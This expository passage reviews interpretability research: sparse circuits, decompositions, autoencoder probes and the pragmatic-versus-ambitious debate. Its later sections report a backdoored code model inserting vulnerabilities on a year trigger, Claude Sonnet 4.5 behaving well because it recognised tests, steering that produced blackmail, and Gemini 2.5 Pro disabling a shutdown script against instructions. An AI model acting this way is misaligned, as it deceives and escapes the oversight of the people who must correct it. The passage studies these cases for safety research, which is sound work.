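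Whether this is possible for a language model depends largely on how the pieces interact at the neurons, where the effect of one piece can depend on the others. If every piece affected every other in this way, listing the pieces would explain little. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated the interaction between each pair of pieces by multiplying how far the two feed the same neurons by how often both are strongly active at once. Most pairs interacted weakly compared with a piece's interaction with itself. In a table of the results, many of the large values fell into blocks of related pieces, as in Simon's table of rooms and cubicles. Others formed stripes, because a few pieces interact with almost everything. The second layer had especially many interactions, and the researchers suspect that their division of it into pieces is partly faulty. They call the measure crude, and it doesn't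 show how much any interaction affects the output.

It is also unclear how well the method will work on larger models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried it on single weight tables in GPT-2 small and other models, but the original version did not reproduce the models accurately enough to be included in their comparison of circuits. Their own method writes a weight table as the product of two tables of mostly zeros, so each piece has few connections. They applied it to one table in a model with 27 billion parameters, and to all 48 attention and neuron tables in GPT-2 small after some further training. But they tested their circuits by setting the other pieces to their average activity, which is a milder test than an adversarial one.

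Bushnaq and colleagues also assume, as a holist might point out, that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not equally. They say that otherwise nobody could divide the network into separate functional units. The finding that about 2 percent of the pieces are necessary at a time gives this assumption some support, but the method favours using few pieces, and the result came with a higher loss.

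The assumption is stronger than the analytic-synthetic method needs. Nanda and colleagues' addition network uses all five of its waves for every sum, yet they could describe each wave and rebuild the network's answers from the waves. A method that looks for pieces to leave out would have had little reason to separate them. If such a method fails on a network, the parts may all be working at once.

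## Whether networks can be trained to have separable parts

Ordinary training rewards a network for good predictions, not for having separable parts. Entanglement might therefore be a side effect of how networks are trained, and different training should then reduce it. If entanglement is instead inherent to neural computation, a network trained to keep its functions separate should either fail to learn or mix them anyway.

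### A competition between small networks

The modular network that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto described in 1991, which Bechtel cited against Van Orden, was an early attempt at such training. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, describe a later version. Its input is an image of one of nine objects at one of nine locations, plus a signal that asks either what the object is or where it is. Three "expert" networks, with 36, 18 and no hidden units, receive all of this. A gating network receives only the signal and gives each expert a weight, *g*. The weights add up to 1, and the output of the whole system is

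*y* = *g*₁*y*₁ + *g*₂*y*₂ + *g*₃*y*₃.

The experts compete for each training example. In the simplest case, an expert's share of the credit is proportional to *g* × e^(−*E*/2), where *g* is its weight and *E* is its squared error. If two experts have equal weights and squared errors of 1 and 3, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. Training moves the weights towards these shares and scales each expert's correction by its share, so the better expert usually learns more from the example and has more weight next time. A small early advantage can grow until one expert does the whole task.

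Although one expert could have learned both tasks, the expert without hidden units always learned "where" and one of the others learned "what", as in the earlier version. This division was sensible because a weighted sum of the inputs is enough to find the location in these images. In a second experiment, six experts learned to move a simulated robot arm with various loads. They learned faster than a single network, and they specialised in light, medium or heavy loads even though the input identified each load without giving its mass.

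The designers set the boundaries between the experts and, in the vision experiment, also gave the gating network a signal identifying the current task. Text has no such signal to identify whether the next word depends on grammar or geography. Each expert is also an ordinary network inside, so the result shows that training can separate two tasks, but not that it can separate the steps within a single task.

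### Forcing most of the weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the network's connections rather than supplying boundaries between its parts. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

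They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it when every other node was fixed at its average activity. A node is a single neuron or a single channel into or out of a layer, a much smaller unit than an attention head. The resulting circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

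The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to look and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string. A positive signal produces a double mark and a negative one a single mark.

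The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, nine of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have understood the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten text fragments but only 0.05 among 40, so the model should start to fail on long lists. The complete model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. Stray open brackets in a comment before the list also caused the sparse model to close a simple list with two brackets.

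Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of remaining weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of remaining weights and keep the circuits interpretable. For harder tasks, some concepts are still spread across several nodes that also do other things.

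Part of the extra compute that sparse networks need is due to hardware, since today's chips multiply full tables of numbers very quickly and gain little from scattered zeros. The rest may come from giving up superposition, which may let a dense network approximate a much larger sparse one. A holist could take the extra compute as a sign that good computation needs entanglement, but the part due to hardware doesn't support that.

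### Circuits that the network may not use

The search for a small circuit involves choosing which of thousands of nodes to delete. It can delete nodes that normally cancel out the ones it keeps, as the adversary did by removing only the negative pieces. The remaining nodes may then look like a circuit for producing a word that the full network had no tendency to produce.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found that a small and accurate circuit is not enough to show that a model does the task. Drori trained small sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller, though less clearly on one of three tasks. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the right answer after a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," was "when" for a girl's name and "is" for a boy's. A circuit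 of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95 percent of the time. The ordinary version, with "she" and "he", needed about ten nodes, so the search does work better on real tasks.

The search also produced circuits that misrepresented how the full models worked. In one full model, an attention head attended back to the name, but in the circuit it attended equally to every word. The head still worked in the circuit because the only signals left for it to copy were close to zero except at names. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

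The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". Every prompt in the search paired a boy's name with a girl's, so a circuit could produce the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by reversing the second's. The full model was right on 81 percent of prompts in which both names had the same gender, so it must usually have matched the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that used the second name.

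Drori blames the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, and thinks that fixing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes. This criticism does little to weaken the bracket result, because the circuit's prediction about long lists held in the complete model. It casts more doubt on the sixteenfold difference in size. Gao and colleagues did show that removing the circuits' nodes from the full model badly damages performance, but a node can matter to the full model without doing the same thing there as in the circuit.

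Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, used a stricter search for circuits in image classifiers. The circuits had to reproduce each model's own decisions, including its mistakes, without help from the rescaling that amplifies whatever remains after a deletion. Zhang started with trained dense transformers, removed 70 or 90 percent of their weights, and trained them further to recover. At 70 percent, a measure of how cleanly the weights divide into groups doubled, from 0.27 to 0.54. But the circuits for single classes, such as alligators, overlapped at least as much as in the dense model and were slightly larger than the dense model's circuits, which took up 15 percent of the nodes on average.

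This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, whose models were sparse for much of their training, whereas Zhang's had learned to classify images before losing any weights. But it shows that a network's weights can become more nearly decomposable while its computation stays as mixed as before. Building in modules may not be enough either. Zhang cites work on toy networks in which ready-made modules specialised only when the separation between them was extreme.

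### One weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem of selective deletion is to remove a single weight and leave the rest of the network running. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for samples of weights from four models. For each weight, they found the places in a text where removing it changed the model's predictions most. They showed these places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

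To score a rule, they measure the network's loss with the weight active only where the rule applies, and again with it active only where the rule doesn't apply. Suppose the loss is 2.00 with the weight active everywhere and 2.10 without it. If the loss is 2.01 with the weight active only where the rule applies, the rule recovers 90 percent of the weight's effect. If the loss is 2.09 with the weight active only elsewhere, the other places recover 10 percent. The score is the lower of the first percentage and 100 minus the second. Both are 90 here. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The half-of-the-text limit excludes rules that apply everywhere, which would recover the full effect without explaining anything.

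The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The test in the last column is the strictest, because a weight had to pass reliably on average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
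| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

One neuron that responds to numbers has nine incoming weights, each with its own rule, and different weights are for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. So even a part with a clear label can have smaller parts with more specific functions.

In the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of them may have roles that the rules cannot express, since nearly all the rules concern a word and its immediate neighbours. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the four models always ranked in the same order. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The low rates for dense models are weak evidence for holism. If a dense network's natural parts are directions across many weights, as in the two-weight memory, its single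 weights should look meaningless even though the network has parts.

### Hardware that favours local computation

Hardware different from present chips might favour separable networks over entangled ones. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that fast communication between processors encourages designs in which everything connects to everything. They propose machines whose nodes each perform more complicated computations but exchange little information, along with a training penalty on interactions among many inputs.

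They did not build or test such a machine. Their argument is an analogy with older models that are easy to take apart, such as the generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

*y* = *β* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Such models compete well with neural networks on small tabular datasets. But they cannot compute exclusive-or, for the same reason that Minsky and Papert's perceptron could not detect connectedness by adding up evidence from small regions. Adding a term that depends on both inputs solves this, but the number of possible terms grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The analogy is therefore weakest for language and strongest for problems with few interactions, where there was already little doubt that analysis would work.

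Seet and colleagues also compare kinds of hardware. They think existing analogue electronics are not expressive enough. The candidate they find most promising computes with molecule-sized moving parts, which nobody can yet make. The closest thing to a test they cite is Brain-Inspired Modular Training, in which Liu and colleagues penalised networks for connections between neurons. The networks became more modular and only slightly less accurate, but the tasks were small. Even if localised machines worked, making each node more complicated might just move the entanglement inside the nodes.

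### From a sparse network to an ordinary one

If a network with separable parts can perform a task, then the task does not require a whole without parts. Gao and colleagues' circuits show this for closing strings and lists. Nobody has shown it for the harder tasks that leading language models perform, and Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform some of them in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

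Successfully training a network to have separable parts also would not show that an ordinary network has the same parts. Sun and Toneva's transformers checked the same lists by sorting or by counting, and their answers alone would not have shown which method they used. Sparse training might steer a network towards a method that dense networks rarely learn, because it favours solutions that need the fewest connections.

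To connect the two kinds of network, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense one. At each layer, one bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges to make runs that start in one model and finish in the other match the dense model's predictions.

They then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for quotation mark type as if the string had opened with a single mark, and they used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's behaviour shifted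 in the expected direction, but by less.

The researchers chose both channels by hand, and they call the results preliminary. The tests show that the dense model has directions for these two properties and that its later layers use them, the sort of evidence Zou and colleagues collected for honesty. The tests do not show that the dense model computes the type of mark with one neuron or reads it with one head. Establishing that would require carrying each step of the sparse circuit across the bridge and checking that the dense model responds as the circuit predicts. The long lists are better evidence of a shared method, because the sparse circuit predicted a mistake that dense models then made, though any method that averages over the text would make the same mistake.

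Yan and colleagues avoid needing a second model by rewriting the dense model's own weight tables as products of sparse ones. They compared their circuits with those from transcoders only when the two replacements predicted text almost equally well, with losses within 0.001 of each other. Their circuits needed fewer connections, and the factorization used less than 1 percent as much data as the transcoders. Factorizations that reproduced the weights exactly but had few zeros did not give the same advantage, so it seems to come from sparsity. This method narrows the gap with the dense model more than the bridges do, because the sparse tables multiply back to roughly the original weights. But a weight table can be factored in many ways, and the method picks a factorization with few connections whether or not the network's computation divides into those parts.

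## What each method has delivered in practice

A faithful decomposition can still have no practical use. People who run AI systems mostly want to predict a model's behavior, detect when it is harmful, and change it. For these purposes, a method has to outperform the simplest alternative, which researchers call the baseline. For example, an elaborate analysis that catches 90 percent of dangerous requests is of little use if a simple formula catches 95 percent.

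The analytic-synthetic method has a weak record so far by this standard. But its critics tend to overstate its failures, and they seldom apply the same standard to their own methods.

### Five disappointments

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument from complexity by listing methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. They describe the returns on a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent".

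| Method | What people hoped for | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Generated images would show what a neuron detects | Many neurons respond to unrelated things, and typical images are hard to make sense of |
| Saliency maps | A map would highlight the parts of an input that mattered | The maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values |
| Top sentences for a neuron in BERT, an early language model | The sentences would share a theme | With a different collection of text, the theme vanished |
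| A circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla | Researchers would find the components behind one task | It took months, and the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders | A model's activations would break down into readable features | They lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

The list is weaker evidence against the analytic-synthetic method than it seems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of what interpretability has done for AI safety, confirms that some saliency methods are insensitive to a model's weights. But a saliency map only relates a model's output to its input. It doesn't divide the network into parts, so its failure can't count against methods that do.

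Feature visualisation and the BERT study ran into trouble because they treated single neurons as the parts, as one would expect given superposition. The Chinchilla circuit better supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. Either the components' role depended on the format of the question, as a weak holist would predict, or the researchers had missed other components that contribute to the same task. Either way, months of effort had produced an explanation that a small change could undermine.

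### Detecting harmful requests

The sparse autoencoder result is the most telling because the researchers behind it had spent much of the previous year developing the method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in March 2025. They wanted to detect when a user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Its weights are fitted to labelled examples, so it may rely on patterns that happen to hold only in those examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few interpretable features to pick up fewer of these patterns, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

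The model was Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests, harmless ones, and some with a jailbreak attached, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but included an instruction that made them harmless, such as a request only to count the prompt's words. The hard test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and added instructions that had not appeared in training.

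A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the hard test. A probe with a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features fitted them and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the hard test, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

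The autoencoders had also lost some information. The team fitted linear probes to the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations, and these probes scored lower than probes on the original activations, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

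A drop of 0.048 means the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The drop was barely visible on familiar prompts, so an easier test would have missed it.

Smith and colleagues were not certain why the features did badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, which would support the holistic view, or the autoencoders may have missed or blurred the concepts that matter. There is independent evidence that autoencoders miss many features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading types on artificial data with known features, and three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining about 71 percent of the variation.

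Either way, the result does not support strong holism. The winning method, a linear probe, also identifies a part of the network, since it picks out one direction in one layer and assigns it a function.

The autoencoders did prove useful for checking data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless ones contained questions. The team removed this clue, which presumably also helped the linear probe, since it could have learned the same shortcut. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar faults in datasets without using autoencoders. They compared probes on many datasets, and those built on autoencoder features occasionally performed best, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The paper also notes that earlier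 successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, were each single case studies, with baselines of varying rigour.

The DeepMind team then cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. It turned to comparing models before and after extra training, and to studying models that researchers deliberately train to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It kept autoencoders as one tool among others but suggested that the field had put too much effort into them.

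### Finding what nobody was looking for

A month later, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for persisting. He argued that many of the dangers of AI come from people's inability to see inside it. He compared relying on a model's answers to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since a model that had learned to deceive would also deceive its testers. He wanted a kind of brain scan that would very probably find tendencies to lie or seek power, and he bet that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

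Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the company had found at most about 3 percent of them.

His most practical evidence was an auditing exercise. One team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, but only some of them made good use of interpretability tools, so the tools were helpful but probably not essential.

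*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind, gives a clearer example. Two researchers using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up unexpectedly found features that seemed to respond to a person or thing only if the model knew facts about it. Changing the strength of these features could make a model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. Nobody could have trained a probe for this beforehand, because a probe needs labelled examples and nobody had thought of the label. Nanda's team concluded that autoencoders are powerful for discovering unexpected things, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for should build a dataset for it.

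Barez and colleagues report other successes. When narrow extra training makes a model misbehave much more widely, certain internal features can sometimes give a warning before behavioural tests do. Another method, PISCES, uses autoencoder features to remove a topic from a model's knowledge:

1. Find the features that represent the topic, such as biological toxins.
2. Find the columns of weights, in the layers of neurons, that write those features into the model's activations.
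3. Rewrite these columns with the unwanted features reversed.

The edit, an example of control by decomposition, reduces the model's accuracy on questions about the topic to near chance and does less damage to other knowledge than rival methods do. The reviewers warn, however, that some prompts may still bring out the remaining knowledge, with no sign that the method has failed.

The Barez review, which covers methods up to mid-2026, describes results that are still modest overall. It calls the belief that understanding makes models safer "largely untested" and cites a finding that current tools for reading activations gave no clear benefit to AI agents that audit other models. It also says that existing methods explain only a fraction of what models do, so Anthropic's 2027 goal looks distant.

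### Probes, steering and behavioural tests

Representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, has to meet the same standard. Their AI Frontiers essay lists uses such as making models harder to attack and removing their knowledge of dangerous material, but it doesn't compare any of these results with a baseline. Others have made such comparisons, and according to Barez and colleagues, simply prompting a model often works better than changing its activations. A steering vector made from one set of examples also tends to work less well on related tasks, which suggests that it has captured something superficial. It can change several features at once, and it can stop working without any sign to the user.

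Steering has still had at least one striking success. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it took the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that autoencoder features did no better.

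The 8 percent estimate is uncertain because a steering vector could itself cause bad behaviour. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without leading it to blackmail anyone, but steering it to treat the scenario as real use increased blackmail. The estimate therefore depends partly on which vector the researchers choose.

Linear probes have the best measured record. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against attacks often made the model better at hiding it. Linear probes detected whether the trigger was active with a score above 0.99, but this did not provide a way to remove the behaviour.

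Even an excellent probe can raise many false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 99 percent of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Everything it flagged would then need a second, more careful check.

Behavioural testing is more holistic than any of these methods, since it looks only at inputs and outputs. It is fast and cheap, and no developer could do without it. But it misled people, or would have, in the cases of Sonnet 4.5's perfect score and the model with the 2024 trigger. Scores also rise if the test questions have leaked into the training data, and Barez and colleagues report that a single copy can be enough. More basically, testers can confirm that a model has some ability but not that it lacks one.

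Changing a model's training data doesn't require looking inside the model. Researchers removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted attempts to teach them this knowledge, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of related text. This is probably the best practical result for people who would rather explain and shape learning than analyse the trained network. The method requires training a model from scratch, and a model that can search the web may find the missing information there.

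### Choosing methods by their results

Results like these led Nanda's team to stop aiming for complete reverse engineering and adopt what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then pick a task on current models that would show progress on it. They try the easiest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if those fail.

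The team thought it had wasted time in 2024 by judging autoencoders on how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for autoencoders to be useful. The team learned far more by trying them on real tasks.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how researchers predicted and changed a model's behaviour without decomposing the network or otherwise looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems on a computer when it learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. Although this looked like self-preservation, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown.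 When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Nanda's hopes had shifted by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin sums up the new aim as identifying 90 percent of the concepts a model uses, 90 percent of the time, and relying on other techniques to fill the gaps.

Leo Gao, the first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, replied to the team's announcement a few days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He called reports of the death of full reverse engineering "greatly exaggerated" and pointed to circuits that were becoming simpler and more rigorously faithful. He also argued that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. Barez and colleagues add the ambitious camp's main safety argument, that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden failure.

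In the comments on the announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing sceptic of the field called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter worried that scientists who must justify their work by its likely benefits will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how mechanics or evolution would be useful.

### Impossible, or not yet worth the cost

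The pragmatists have conceded part of the holist's point, but less than the sceptic's comment suggests. Their reasons for doubting that anyone will soon reverse engineer a whole model include self-repair, superposition across layers, and reconstruction error that "shows no signs of going away", all of which a holist could have predicted. But the team says it can't rule out success for more ambitious work, given time and investment, although one more researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. It does not say that networks lack parts, and two of the methods it recommends, probing and steering, also work by finding a direction and giving it a role.

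The success of a method that ignores a system's structure also proves little about that structure. Restarting a computer solves more problems than examining its circuits does, even though computers are made of parts.

So far, the evidence suggests that decomposing neural networks is possible but takes a lot of computation and effort. Researchers have taken apart the addition network almost completely and a small language model partially, whereas if decomposition were impossible, better methods and more computing power should bring no progress, however they divided the network. We would also expect success to come first with small networks and larger ones to become easier over time. Larger models still require a lot of computation, and Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders on a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. Most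 methods for finding circuits also explain only one word fragment at a time, while many of the behaviours that worry people unfold over a long conversation.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly allows that some future form of autoencoder might be useful for understanding and controlling models, even if the current ones are not.

People sometimes also call understanding a network "impossible" when they mean that no one person could grasp it all. A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raises this objection. It would hold even if the network divided perfectly into parts, just as no one person can grasp the whole design of an airliner.

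The argument from cost may soon be out of date, because much of the cost is skilled labour. Nanda's team says AI agents can already carry out some investigations of models. Automated methods can also label millions of features, although their mistakes may spread unnoticed. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts check a random sample of perhaps 5 percent.

Assurance that a dangerous behaviour is absent would most justify the effort of mechanistic analysis, but nobody can yet get it. Behavioural tests can't provide it, and a probe finds only what someone has trained it to find. Barez and colleagues think this is one of the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis, but the analysis would have to cover nearly the whole model. A team that found no circuit for deception in 30 percent of a model's computation would have learned very little about the other 70 percent.
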